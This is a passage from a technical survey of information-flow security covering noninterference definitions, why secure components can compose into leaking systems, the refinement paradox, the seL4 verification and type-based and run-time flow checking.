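On the leaking machine, low sees only 1s if high uses the strategy "enter 1 XOR x" and only 0s if high uses "enter x", so the machine fails. With the order reversed, low may receive either bit in each round whatever strategy high uses, so the machine passes.

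Restrictiveness also rules out the leak. It requires that, after the machine outputs a 0 to high, the inputs 0 and 1 lead to states that look alike to low, but low's next bit is 0 after one input and 1 after the other. Whether generalized noninterference rules out the leak depends on the version. The machine satisfies the version in the table, which allows x to change to compensate for a change in y. Zakinthinos and Lee note that McCullough's original version allowed high outputs to change only after the altered input. The machine fails that version because x comes before y.

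Strategies complicate verification and are not always necessary. Clark and Hunt prove that for deterministic programs it is enough to consider inputs fixed in advance, because high can predict every output and so gains no extra power by reacting to outputs. Van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, show that the input-based and strategy-based definitions also coincide in asynchronous systems where high may always wait, because the system might postpone all of high's actions until after everything low sees. The button machine passes both tests in this setting, since high can never be sure of pressing first. The result does not cover the XOR machine, because that machine cannot continue until high responds.

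The two definitions differ again when users share a clock. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) formulates both for that setting and shows that an algorithm can decide whether any given finite-state system satisfies either one.

### Building the definitions from parts

McLean noticed in 1994 that many of these definitions have a common form. They require that, for any two traces of the system, the system also has a trace that combines certain parts of them. For separability, the combined trace takes its high events from one trace and its low events from the other. For generalized noninterference, it takes its high inputs from one and its low events from the other, and its high outputs need not come from either. McLean called the functions that combine traces in this way selective interleaving functions. High inputs,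 high outputs, low inputs and low outputs can each come from the first trace, the second or neither, which gives 3⁴ = 81 types of function. Halpern and Petride proved that none of the 81 expresses nondeducibility on strategies.

Heiko Mantel's *Possibilistic Definitions of Security* (2000) takes a more flexible approach, building the definitions from small "basic security predicates". The designer sorts events into those the observer sees, those that are confidential, and those that are neither. Each predicate requires that making a particular change to the confidential events in a possible trace, and adjusting the events that are neither if needed, gives a possible trace with the same visible events. The change is removing all confidential events in one predicate, deleting the last one in another, and inserting one in others.

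Noninference applies the removal predicate to all high events. Generalized noninference applies it only to high inputs and lets high outputs adjust. Generalized noninterference combines deletion and insertion of high inputs, in forms that leave everything before the altered event unchanged, as McCullough's original definition requires. Separability combines deletion and insertion of all high events, but inserts an event only where the preceding high events make it possible. Zakinthinos and Lee's perfect security property differs from separability only in that it also takes the preceding low events into account, although the two definitions look quite different in their original notation.

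Definitions written in this common form can also share proofs. Mantel gave general unwinding conditions in *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties*, so a verifier no longer needs a new unwinding theorem for every definition. He later showed in *The Framework of Selective Interleaving Functions and the Modular Assembly Kit* (2005) that his kit can express everything McLean's functions can, and more. Grewe, Mantel and colleagues formalised the kit in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in *I-MAKS* (2018). However, TU Darmstadt's *Characteristics of Basic Security Predicates* reports that the original predicates don't always suffice in practice, and that researchers have added new ones without agreed criteria for what counts as a basic security predicate.

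### Shared information and causal flow

All these definitions describe what low could infer about high, which is different from whether high influences low. McLean argued in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) that nondeducibility captures the sharing of information, not its flow. If H is a possible sequence of high inputs and L a possible low observation, nondeducibility requires p(H | L) > 0. Since p(H | L) · p(L) = p(L | H) · p(H), p(H | L) is positive exactly when p(L | H) is. The condition is therefore symmetric, but a security policy normally lets information flow from low to high and not from high to low.

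In McLean's example, a low user picks a number from a set, and the system shows it to a high user, who must then pick a different one. A low user who picked 7 knows that the high user did not pick 7, so the system fails nondeducibility even though the only influence runs from low to high. McLean thought nondeducibility was better suited to compartments that must be isolated from each other in both directions.

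To recover a direction, McLean brought in time. His flow model requires that

p(Lₜ | past H, past L) = p(Lₜ | past L),

so that once we know low's history, high's history adds nothing to our prediction of what low sees at time t. High may still learn from low, because the condition doesn't restrict what low's past reveals about high's future.

Generalized noninterference is directional too, but it protects only high inputs. A key generator may turn a low seed into a secret key. If someone adds a channel that sends the key to low users, the system still satisfies the definition, because there was no high input to protect. McLean addressed this by treating programs as inputs. The key generator then counts as a high input, so protecting high inputs also protects the key.

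Other researchers had instead extended generalized noninterference to protect high outputs directly. McLean's counterexample was an "audit first" system, which must write each low output to a high audit file before releasing it to low, so that nobody can crash the machine before the output is recorded. The extended definitions reject this system because low's output depends statistically on an earlier high event, the audit entry. But the entry does not cause the output, since both come from the same low activity. McLean concluded that a breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

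The flow model may accept this system, because low's earlier history could already be enough to predict the output. McLean did not claim that the model always separates correlation from cause. He thought the Bell–LaPadula rules came close to doing so if engineers took the rules' undefined terms "read" and "write" to mean causal influence, as most did.

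## Why secure components can combine into an insecure system

Engineers rarely verify a large system in one piece. They check each component separately and infer that the whole system is secure. Sometimes they have no choice, because vendors are often unwilling to reveal how their products work inside, as Mantel (2002) points out in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*. This method is sound only if connecting components that have a security property always produces a system that has it too. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, calls such a property composable, or a hook-up property. McCullough had found in the late 1980s that neither nondeducibility nor generalized noninterference is composable.

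### Two machines that count

Brackin, McCullough and colleagues describe the counterexample with two machines, A and B. Machine A receives and sends any number of high messages. At some point it sends a low "stop" signal, then sends "odd" or "even" to low, depending on the total number of high messages it had received and sent before the stop.

On its own, A reveals nothing about its high inputs. Suppose the low user reads "even". If the high user had sent one more message, A could have sent one more too, and the total would still have been even. The low user cannot see A's high outputs, so either report is compatible with any high inputs.

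Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal as a low input. It too can balance an extra high input with an extra high output before the signal arrives.

When the two machines are connected, each sends its high messages to the other, and A also sends B its stop signal. High users outside can still send messages to either machine, and low users read both reports. The table tracks the two counts through a run with no outside message and a run with one.

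| Event | Counts (A, B), no outside message | Counts (A, B), one outside message |
|---|---|---|
| A high user sends A a message | does not happen | 1, 0 |
| A sends B a message | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B sends A a message | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| A sends the stop signal | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Reports to low | even, even | odd, even |

The result does not depend on how many messages the machines exchange. Let a and b be the numbers of outside high messages that reach A and B, x the number that A sends B, and y the number that B sends A. A's count is a + x + y and B's is b + x + y. They differ by a − b, which has the same parity as a + b. The two reports therefore agree exactly when the outside high users have sent an even number of messages. A malicious high program can signal a 1 by sending one message and a 0 by sending none, and a low user can read the bit without error.

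Each machine was secure because it could send an extra high output without affecting anything a low observer could see. Once the machines are connected, A's extra output becomes an input to B. If A sends one more message to change its own report from odd to even, B's report changes too. The machines can still change both reports together, but neither can change its own report alone.

### How restrictiveness repairs the failure

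Restrictiveness, McCullough's replacement, constrains how a machine responds to every high input. In particular, a high input followed immediately by a low input must leave the machine in a state that looks the same to a low observer as if the low input had come alone. B violates this condition because, when a high message arrives just before the stop signal, B has no time to send a balancing message and its report changes. A satisfies it because A decides when to stop and can send a balancing message first.

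So B is the machine that needs repair. One way to repair it is to let it keep counting until it reports, instead of stopping at the stop signal. B can then send a balancing message after the stop signal, when A has finished counting, so all four pairs of reports are possible whatever the high users do.

The hook-up theorem says that connecting two restrictive machines, A and B, always gives a restrictive machine. A state of the combined machine is a pair, one state of A and one of B, and two pairs look alike to a low observer if their A parts look alike and their B parts look alike. Because each machine is restrictive, states that look alike still do after an input from outside. When A produces an output, it can produce a sequence with the same low outputs from any state that looks the same to the low observer, although the high outputs may differ. Some of these outputs are inputs to B. Both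 sequences give B the same low inputs, and B is restrictive, so its states still look alike afterwards. The same argument applies when B produces the output. The combined machine is therefore restrictive, and connecting it to a third restrictive machine gives another.

Generalized noninterference fails at the step where A's changed high outputs reach B. The property allows B to compensate for the change by altering its own high outputs, and if A and B are connected in a loop, those outputs go back to A.

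The theorem also covers unverified programs. Brackin and colleagues show that a program is automatically restrictive if it receives messages only from its own level or below and sends messages only to its own level or above. A Trojan horse under these limits cannot make the system leak.

This assurance has several costs:

- The definition applies only to "input total" machines, which accept every input at any time. A machine that can refuse an input reveals something about its state by accepting one. Such a machine may be secure, but the theorem does not cover it.
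- Shared resources are awkward to model. The designer can add a process that manages the resource, and must then ask whether this process always replies and is itself secure. Brackin and colleagues also developed a variant for machines that share variables.
- Restrictiveness rejects some machines that would be safe to connect. Johnson and Thayer showed in 1988 that a weaker property, forward correctability, is also composable. Mantel later weakened it further by dropping its condition on deleting a high input immediately before a low one.
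- Like generalized noninterference, it protects high inputs only, so McLean's leaking key generator passes this test too.

### Chains and loops

In 1994, McLean distinguished three kinds of connection to find out which ones can make a combination of secure systems insecure. In a product, two systems run side by side and exchange nothing. In a cascade, the outputs of one are the inputs of the other. In feedback, the second system also sends outputs back to the first. Product and feedback are enough to build any connection of two systems.

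McLean explained the results using selective interleaving functions, which combine two traces into a new one. When two systems are connected, what the first sends in its new trace must match what the second receives in its new trace.

Separability passes this test even in a loop. Both systems copy all their high events from one trace and all their low events from the other, so the messages between them match. Noninference also passes, because both systems delete all their high messages. Generalized noninterference doesn't fix the high outputs, so the first system's new trace may include a message that the second system's new trace doesn't. In a cascade, the second system's trace can be adjusted by changing its high outputs, which go elsewhere. In a loop, those outputs return to the first system, so its trace must be adjusted too, and repeated adjustments may never produce two traces that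 match.

| Property of both components | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Perfect security property | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Restrictiveness | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| Generalized noninference | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |

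Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) confirmed McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is composable when there is no feedback. In the counting machine example, if B sent its high messages to an outside high user instead of to A, the counts would be a + x and b + x + y. B could then change y without affecting A, and low would learn nothing by comparing the reports.

McLean originally concluded that cascading preserves generalized noninference too. Zakinthinos and Lee traced the error to an unstated assumption in the proof, and McLean corrected it in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* (1996). In a small counterexample, one machine sends a high message, "yes" if a high user has pressed a button and "no" otherwise. It has no low events, so it satisfies the property. A second machine sends low a 1 after "yes", a 0 after "no", and a random bit if no message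 arrives. Low can receive either bit without any high input, so this machine satisfies the property as well. But when the first machine feeds the second, a message always arrives, and low can tell whether the button was pressed. Again, a component's security depended on a possibility that the connection removed, here the possibility of receiving no message.

Possibilistic properties ignore probability, so components that satisfy them may still leak information. McLean gives an example in which a loop does more than amplify such leaks. Each of two machines takes in high messages and passes them on. When a cancel signal arrives, a machine with no message waiting reports "nothing to cancel" to low half the time, and a machine that holds a message never does. If each machine works much faster than high can send messages, it has always cleared them before the signal comes. Low then sees the report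 half the time whatever high does, so the machine's capacity as a covert channel is zero.

When the machines are connected in a loop, they pass a high message back and forth, so one of them must be holding it when the signal comes. They therefore never both report "nothing to cancel" if high has sent something, but they do a quarter of the time if high has sent nothing. The loop combines two channels of zero capacity into one with a capacity of roughly 0.16 bits per symbol (McLean gives 0.17).

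Composition also affects tools in current use. Jif and JSFlow check information flow in Java and JavaScript programs. They enforce "progress-insensitive" noninterference, which ignores what a low observer learns from whether a program keeps producing output. According to Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, two programs that each satisfy this condition can form an insecure system when run in parallel, even if the scheduler gives both a fair share of time.

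### Checking a new connection

Designers sometimes need feedback and cannot obtain restrictiveness. Mantel summarises two remedies by Zakinthinos and Lee that keep generalized noninterference intact. One is to insert a delay into every loop that carries high messages, so that feedback arrives only after the next low event. With such a delay, messages that B sends before the stop reach A when A has finished counting, and B can again change its own report alone. (McLean's loop also needs instant delivery, because neither machine holds a message that is in transit.)

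The other remedy is to make every feedback path pass through at least three components, which Mantel calls an "astonishing" result. The result assumes that each message has only one sender and one receiver. If one stop signal reached three counting machines in a ring, their three counts together would include every internal message twice, so their combined reports would reveal whether the number of outside high messages was odd.

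Mantel derived these and many earlier results from one lemma about merging the traces of two components, which he compares to closing a zipper. The lemma depends on which events each component's proof may adjust (the high outputs, in generalized noninterference) and whether one component's adjustments affect the other.

For a designer who wants to keep generalized noninterference, this gives an order of checks for each pair of components that a new connection joins:

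1. Both sides must classify each shared event as high or low in the same way, and the receiver must be able to accept anything the sender may send. Zakinthinos and Lee guarantee acceptance by requiring input totality, and McLean by stating a condition on the interface.
2. List the events that each side's proof treats as adjustable. If none of them crosses the interface, both proofs still hold after the connection.
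3. If adjustable events cross in one direction only, the receiver must stay secure when extra high messages arrive. Generalized noninterference already requires this.
4. If they cross in both directions, each side must also stay secure when an extra high message arrives immediately before a low one. B fails here. The designer can then strengthen the component or break the loop with a delay.

Mantel shows that a component trivially satisfies the usual properties if it handles no confidential events, or if it accepts every input and takes part in no events visible to low. An engineer can therefore attach an unverified program to the high side of a system, provided it has no direct path to low. Only components that handle both confidential events and events visible to low need verification, and Mantel recommends keeping their number small.

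The checks apply to the old components as well as the new one. A proof that treats a high output as adjustable may be valid while the output goes to a printer, but it can fail once someone connects the output to a program that reports to low. If an AI agent adds tools and other agents while it runs, each new connection would need the same checks.

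## Why refining a secure specification can make it leak

In stepwise refinement, a programmer starts with a specification that leaves some choices open and settles them one after another until a computer can run the result. For example, a specification may allow a search to return any matching file, and the finished program returns the first. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the usual definition, under which one specification refines another if it permits only behaviours that the other also permits. Any program whose traces are a subset of the specification's is therefore a correct implementation.

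This definition suits large projects. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, points out that refining a program in several steps still produces a refinement of the original, and that refining one small part does not undo colleagues' work on the rest. Refinement also preserves many ordinary requirements. If no trace of the specification contains a network write after a file read, no trace in a subset does either. Ryan recommends working in modest steps to keep proofs manageable, but concedes that this is harder for security.

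### One secret bit

Jeremy Jacob drew attention to this problem in 1988 and 1989, and computer scientists now call it the refinement paradox. Suppose high holds a secret bit h, and the specification allows the system to send low either 0 or 1, whatever h is. The specification's traces, written as pairs (h, output), are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Low learns nothing about h, because either output can occur with either secret. The program "output h" has only the traces (0, 0) and (1, 1). The specification allows both, so the program is a correct implementation, but it reveals h to low.

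For each value of h, an implementation must keep output 0, output 1 or both. That makes nine possible implementations, including the specification itself.

| | If h = 1, sends only 0 | If h = 1, sends only 1 | If h = 1, sends either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If h = 0, sends only 0** | Secure | Always reveals h | Reveals h when it sends 1 |
| **If h = 0, sends only 1** | Always reveals h | Secure | Reveals h when it sends 0 |
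| **If h = 0, sends either** | Reveals h when it sends 1 | Reveals h when it sends 0 | Secure (the specification) |

All nine are correct by the subset rule, and six of them leak. Under the specification, a low user who received 0 could not rule out h = 1, because the trace (1, 0) was possible. Low's ignorance depended on a trace that did not happen, and the refinement removed it. (Low must know which program is running to exploit this, as the possibilistic definitions assume. In the seL4 proof, Murray and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the code and the configuration.)

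The word "or" in a specification can either leave a choice to the programmer or describe an uncertainty that the running system has to maintain. The subset rule treats both the same way. Morgan states the paradox for the secret itself. If a specification allows a secret to take two values, a program that always gives it the same value is a legal refinement, but the secret is no longer secret. A key generator that always produces the same key is correct in this sense. An update that narrows the range of things an AI model may do could also count as a refinement.

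Goguen and Meseguer's original definition avoids the paradox because it applies to deterministic machines, which have only one behaviour for each sequence of actions, so a refinement has nothing to remove.

### Properties of sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider explain the paradox by distinguishing noninterference from trace properties. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. A verifier can therefore check each trace separately. Noninterference cannot be checked this way, as the shared disk example showed. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, which a system satisfies if its whole set of traces is one of the members.

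Refinement is safe for exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if they contain a set of traces, they also contain every subset of that set. Every trace property is subset-closed when rewritten as a hyperproperty. Some requirements unrelated to secrecy are not, such as a service contract that requires a mean response time of at most one second over all executions. A specification that permits fast and slow runs may satisfy the contract, while an implementation that keeps only the slow ones does not.

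For information flow, the answer depends on the logical form of the definition:

- Generalized noninterference: for all traces t₁ and t₂ in T, there is a trace t₃ in T with the high inputs of t₁ and the low events of t₂.
- Observational determinism: for all traces t₁ and t₂ in T, if their initial states look alike to low, the traces look alike to low.

Removing traces from T cannot make the second statement false, because any pair that remains was already in T. But removing t₃ can make the first statement false. In the one-bit example, let t₁ be (0, 0) and t₂ be (1, 1). Then t₃ must be (0, 1), which is in the specification but not in the program "output h".

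Observational determinism is also a "safety" hyperproperty, which means that every violation shows up in a finite set of partial runs and adding more runs can't repair it. Here, the evidence is two runs that start alike for low and then differ. All safety hyperproperties are subset-closed, because if a subset of T contained such evidence, T would contain it too and would already violate the property.

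Clarkson and Schneider prove that, for possibilistic definitions such as generalized noninterference, any finite set of partial runs could have come from a system that satisfies the definition, because adding traces can always repair the set. Black-box testing can therefore never demonstrate a breach. By contrast, if k runs are always enough to show a violation of a safety hyperproperty, a verifier can check it by proving an ordinary safety property of k combined copies of the system. Tools that compare two copies of a chip or a program use the case k = 2.

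### Making low's view deterministic

In 1995 A. W. Roscoe proposed treating high's behaviour as nondeterministic and requiring that the system still look deterministic to low. If high could influence what low sees, the system would fail this test. Observational determinism applies the same idea to traces. Clarkson and Schneider take their version of it from Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers, who developed theirs for concurrent programs. Refinement preserves both conditions because they leave no choice visible to low that a later step could resolve in a way that leaks.

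However, they reject many harmless systems. Of the nine one-bit implementations, only the two that always send the same bit pass, and the specification itself fails. A machine that ignores high and sends low a coin flip also fails, as does one that shows low a message encrypted under a random key. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for tolerating nondeterminism that low can see. A scheduler may run threads in an unpredictable order that doesn't depend on any secret, and a designer who doesn't know a system's exact probabilities may want to model them as nondeterministic choices. A language model that samples its words would fail if low could see its answers, even if it had no access to secrets.

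### Changing what counts as a refinement

Another response keeps specifications like the one-bit example but forbids the refinements that make them leak. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* divides a program's variables into a visible part v and a hidden part h, and adds a "shadow" H, the set of values that h might have as far as the observer can tell. In the later paper's version of the rule, whenever the implementation can end with values v and h and a shadow Hᵢ, the specification must be able to end with the same v and h and a shadow Hₛ that is a subset of Hᵢ. This ensures that the implementation's observer is at least as uncertain about h as the specification's.

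In the one-bit example, H starts as {0, 1}. The specification "choose v from {0, 1}" leaves H unchanged, but the program v := h shrinks it to {h}. If h is 0, the program ends with v = 0, h = 0 and shadow {0}, while the specification's matching outcome has shadow {0, 1}. Since {0, 1} is not a subset of {0}, the refinement is illegal. The program v := 0 is a legal refinement because it leaves the shadow at {0, 1}. The rule also excludes the key generator that always produces the same key, because its shadow contains only one value.

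A refinement must also stay valid when the program becomes part of a larger one, and Morgan needed several attempts to achieve this. An early version of the rule compared v, h and the shadow separately, so it treated the following two programs as equivalent. Both choose a random bit h, then one sets v to h and the other sets v to 1 − h. Each can end with either value of v, and each reveals h. But if the next statement adds h to v, then v ends as 0 or 2 in the first program and always as 1 in the second. Comparing v, h and the shadow together removes the problem.

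Morgan wanted to keep all the ordinary laws of programming that do not involve hidden variables, and this requires a powerful observer. Consider a program that copies h into v, overwrites v with 0, and then chooses v freely:

```
v := h;  v := 0;  choose v from {0, 1}
   equals       v := h;  choose v from {0, 1}    (the choice overwrites v anyway)
   refines to   v := h                           (leaving v alone is one way to choose it)
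```

The last program reveals h. Since a legal refinement can't reveal more than its specification, the first program must already have revealed h, even though it erased the copy at once. Morgan therefore has to assume an observer who remembers every past value of v. A similar argument shows that the observer must see which statements the program executes, so a test on h reveals its result even if both branches do nothing. Under this relation, a program can't be made secure by erasing its copies of a secret. To check that the relation still allowed useful work, Morgan used it to derive the Dining Cryptographers protocol, in which a group of diners finds out whether one of them paid the bill without learning who.

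Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, let the designer list the properties that must stay secret. A property is secret if, after every run of interest, the observer cannot tell whether the run has it, because some runs that look the same have it and others don't. An implementation is a secrecy-preserving refinement if each of its runs looks like some run of the specification from which the observer could infer at least as much about the listed properties. Such an implementation may still leak anything the designer left off the list, and anything the specification already leaks.

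They also prove that the μ-calculus, a logic that underlies standard model checkers, cannot express this kind of secrecy in general. Instead, they offer a proof method that works with existing tools. The verifier shows that every observable trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification, as in ordinary refinement, and that the implementation can match every step the specification can take. The second condition preserves the alternative runs that kept the observer uncertain. But together the conditions force the implementation to have exactly the same observable traces as the specification. The program that always sends 0 satisfies the definition, but this method cannot prove it secure because the program can't match a step that sends 1.

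### How the seL4 proof reached the C code

The verification of the seL4 kernel followed the deterministic route and is the main evidence that its demands can be manageable. The kernel's developers had already spent about 25 person-years proving that the C code refines an abstract specification, and they estimated that proving information flow security directly on the C code would take even longer. Working on the specification, which is 4,970 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, would take roughly a tenth of the effort, provided that refinement preserved the result.

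Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had adapted nonleakage in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* so that refinement preserves it. Their unwinding condition applies to any two states that look the same to a domain d, to the scheduler and, if the running domain may send information to d, to the running domain. Every state that can follow the first must then look the same to d as every state that can follow the second. Refinement can only remove possible next states, so the condition still holds afterwards.

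The condition also severely restricts the specification. When the two starting states are the same, it requires that no domain can distinguish between the possible next states. So no domain may see the result of a choice that the specification leaves open.

The seL4 specification left such choices open. In some cases the C code made them by reading kernel memory that the specification did not describe, and user programs could observe the result. Each was a possible leak of the kind in the one-bit example. Murray and colleagues made the specification more definite until it left open no choice that user programs could observe, then proved again that the C code refined it. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, and the security proofs took 26. Some nondeterminism remains, for example in how the kernel assigns identifiers to address spaces, but user programs never observe it.

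The work also revealed a channel that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Programs refer to kernel objects through capabilities, unforgeable tokens that grant rights, and the kernel deletes an object when its last capability disappears. A partition that gave up a capability could therefore learn whether another partition still held one for the same object. Murray and colleagues closed the channel by configuring the system to keep a spare copy of every cross-partition capability where no partition can reach it. The C code needed little change beyond a new partition scheduler.

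Besides correct hardware and start-up code, the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler, the linker and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof that the kernel's binary correctly implements the meaning of its C code, which supports the assumption about the compiler.
- The system has a single processor, and devices cannot write to memory on their own. Nelson and colleagues note that all the verified systems they compared are single-threaded, and that extending noninterference to concurrent systems is challenging.
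- Only the timer can interrupt the kernel, so device drivers must repeatedly check whether their device needs attention.
- The communication channels between partitions are permanent.

Refinement preserves a guarantee only for the parts of the machine that the model describes. Murray and colleagues consider moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads. If the kernel failed to clear them when it switched partitions, one partition could use them to pass messages to the next, and the proof might still hold.

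The proof leaves out timing for the same reason, since the model records time only as a count of timer ticks. Murray and colleagues knew of some timing channels when they published. A partition can overrun its time slot by making a system call just before the slot ends, which delays the next partition, and partitions that share a processor cache can affect each other's speed. Later work on seL4 has addressed timing channels.

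## Tracking information flow inside programs

The seL4 proof covers information flow between partitions, but it does not distinguish pieces of data within a partition. Anyone who relies on it must assume that a program that has read a secret may include it in anything it sends. This assumption is too strict for a program that handles both secret and public data, such as an online shop that charges customers' cards and publishes a list of items in stock. Designers can instead label each variable and track data as it moves from one variable to another. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) showed how a compiler can do this tracking before the program runs.

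### Explicit and implicit flows

Suppose the variable `secret` has a high label and the variable `leak` has a low one. The simplest forbidden program copies one into the other:

```
leak := secret
```

This is an explicit flow. The next program never copies `secret` anywhere:

```
if secret mod 2 = 0 then leak := 0 else leak := 1
```

A program can assign only constants to `leak` and still copy the last bit of `secret` into it, by using that bit to choose which constant to assign. This is called an implicit flow, because the information travels through the choice of branch. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, a tutorial that contains this example, also describes a leak through an array. The program fills an array with zeros, writes a 1 at position `secret`, and then searches for the 1. The position where it finds the 1 is the value of `secret`.

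An implicit flow does not even need an assignment to happen. Denning and Denning consider a variable x that is either 0 or 1:

```
y := 1;  if x = 0 then y := 0
```

At the end y always equals x. When x is 1, the program skips the second assignment, and y reveals x all the same.

### Checking a program before it runs

Under their scheme, the programmer declares a fixed label for every variable, and the compiler applies a rule to each construct:

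- The label of an expression is the join of the labels of its variables. Constants have the lowest label.
- For an assignment x := e, the label of e must be able to flow to the label of x.
- For a conditional or a loop, the label of the condition must be able to flow to the label of every variable that the body assigns to.
- For an array assignment a[i] := e, the label of i must also be able to flow to the label of a.

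The lattice lets the compiler do this with little computation. For a long conditional, the compiler needs only the greatest label that is at or below the labels of all the variables the branches assign to.

Most later systems check conditionals at each assignment, using a program-counter label, which is the label of the data that determined which code is running. This label rises to high when the program branches on a secret. An assignment is legal only if both the expression's label and the program-counter label can flow to the target's label. When the branches end, the program-counter label returns to its earlier value, and the program may write to low variables again.

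Errors can also leak information. In one of Denning and Denning's examples, a loop keeps adding a secret number x to a running total and writes its loop counter to a public file. The rules above accept this program, but it stops when the total becomes too large for the machine to store. A reader of the file can then estimate x by dividing the largest storable number by the last counter value. Their remedy was to switch off such interruptions unless the programmer has declared how to respond to them, because the compiler can check a declared response like any other code.

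No compiler can accept exactly the secure programs. Deciding whether "if f(x) halts then y := 0" ever assigns to y would mean deciding whether an arbitrary computation halts, which no algorithm can do in general. The compiler therefore checks the flows that appear in the program's text, whether or not they can occur. If z may not flow to y, it rejects

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

although the assignment can never run.

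### A type system and its soundness theorem

Denning and Denning wrote before Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference, so they could not test their rules against a standard account of what an observer could learn. Some later authors gave every value a label during execution, updated the labels by the same rules, and proved that the compiler's check agreed with the labels. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996) objected that this assumed what needed proving, because nobody had shown that the run-time labels were right. They recast the rules as a type system and proved a theorem about ordinary executions, without labels.

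A type system is a set of rules for classifying the parts of a program. Compilers commonly use one to reject a program that adds a number to a word, for example. Here the types are security levels τ, such as L (low) and H (high):

- An expression of type τ reads only variables at level τ or below.
- A variable of type τ var holds information at level τ or below.
- A command of type τ cmd assigns only to variables at level τ or above.

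In each rule below, the compiler may draw the conclusion under the line if it has established everything above it.

```
x : τ var     e : τ
-----------------------------------      (assignment)
x := e : τ cmd

e : τ     c : τ cmd     c' : τ cmd
-----------------------------------      (conditional)
if e then c else c' : τ cmd

e : τ     c : τ cmd
-----------------------------------      (loop)
while e do c : τ cmd
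```

The compiler may also treat a low expression as high, and a high command as low. The direction reverses for commands because a command that assigns only to high variables also assigns only to variables at low or above. The type H cmd therefore marks the commands that are safe to run when the program-counter label is high.

Take the program "if x = 1 then y := 1 else y := 0", where x is high. The compiler's reasoning depends on the label of y:

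```
              y is high       y is low
x = 1         H               H
y := 1        H cmd           L cmd
y := 0        H cmd           L cmd
whole         H cmd           no type
```

The rule for conditionals requires the condition and both branches to have the same level. When the condition is high and the branches assign to a low variable y, the compiler cannot lower the condition to L or raise the branches to H, so it rejects the program. The same rule applies to loops. The loop "while x > 0 do (y := y + 1; x := x − 1)" adds x to y one unit at a time. If both variables are high, the body has type H cmd and the loop passes. If x is high and y is low, the body has only type L cmd, which does not match the condition, so the compiler rejects the loop.

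The soundness theorem states that well-typed programs satisfy a form of noninterference. Let c be a well-typed program and τ an observer's level. Run c from two memories that agree on every variable at level τ or below. If both runs finish, the final memories also agree on every variable at level τ or below. (What an observer learns when a run does not finish is a separate matter.)

The loop case illustrates the proof. If the condition's level is at or below τ, the condition reads only variables on which the two memories agree, so it has the same value in both runs. Either both loops stop or both run the body once more, and by induction the memories still agree afterwards. If the condition's level is not at or below τ, one run may execute the body more times than the other. But the body then assigns only to variables at or above the condition's level, which the observer cannot see, so the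 visible variables keep their old values in both runs.

This theorem covers every program that the compiler accepts, whereas an unwinding proof covers one system and requires someone to find suitable views for it. The theorem also lets a designer justify rules that look wrong. For example, Volpano and colleagues allow a program to branch on a high variable and, inside each branch, create a temporary low variable whose starting value differs between the branches. The temporary variable then depends on the secret, but the leak goes no further because a branch of type H cmd cannot copy that variable into any low variable, and the program discards it when the branch ends.

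The theorem has limits, which the paper acknowledges. It assumes a deterministic language, since random numbers would break it just as they break the purge definition. It also fails if programmers can declare untrusted data trusted, which practical programs often need to do.

### Run-time monitors and the branch not taken

A system can check flows as a program runs instead of checking the program's text. According to *From dynamic to static and back* (2009), the field began with run-time techniques in the 1970s, moved mostly to static ones in the 1990s, and then returned to run-time ones because modern applications needed more permissive checks. A simple monitor attaches a label to every value and keeps a program-counter label. At each assignment, the variable's new label is the join of the expression's label and the program-counter label. The monitor stops the program if it is about to send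 a high value to a low observer.

This catches the program that tests whether `secret` is even, since `leak` becomes high in both branches. It has trouble with the program that sets y to 1 and then to 0 if x is 0. When x is 0, y becomes high. When x is 1, the program skips the assignment and y keeps its low label. A classic example, which goes back to J. S. Fenton and Dorothy Denning, turns this gap into a complete leak. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, give it in this form, where `secret` is 0 or 1:

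```
public := 1;  temp := 0
if secret = 1 then temp := 1
if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0
```

If `secret` is 1, the program sets `temp` to 1 inside a high branch, so `temp` becomes high. The second condition is false, so `public` remains 1 with a low label. If `secret` is 0, the program skips the first branch, so `temp` remains 0 with a low label. The second condition is then true and depends only on low data, so the program sets `public` to 0 and its label stays low. In both runs `public` equals `secret`, and the monitor lets the program send it to anyone.

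The monitor correctly handled every step that ran. When `secret` is 0, the leak comes from an assignment to `temp` that did not happen, so a monitor that follows one run has no event to react to. A compiler avoids this problem because it reads both branches. Russo and Sabelfeld found that Peter Ørbæk's published rules for labelling values during execution, an example of the approach that Volpano and colleagues had criticised, missed leaks because of the same gap.

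The no-sensitive-upgrade rule closes the gap by forbidding a program to assign to a low variable while the program-counter label is high. Steve Zdancewic proposed the rule, and Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, developed a purely run-time monitor that enforces it for languages such as JavaScript. When `secret` is 1, the monitor now stops the example earlier, at "temp := 1". When `secret` is 0, the program finishes with `public` equal to 0. Every run that finishes gives the same answer, so a low observer can learn something only from whether the monitor stops the program.

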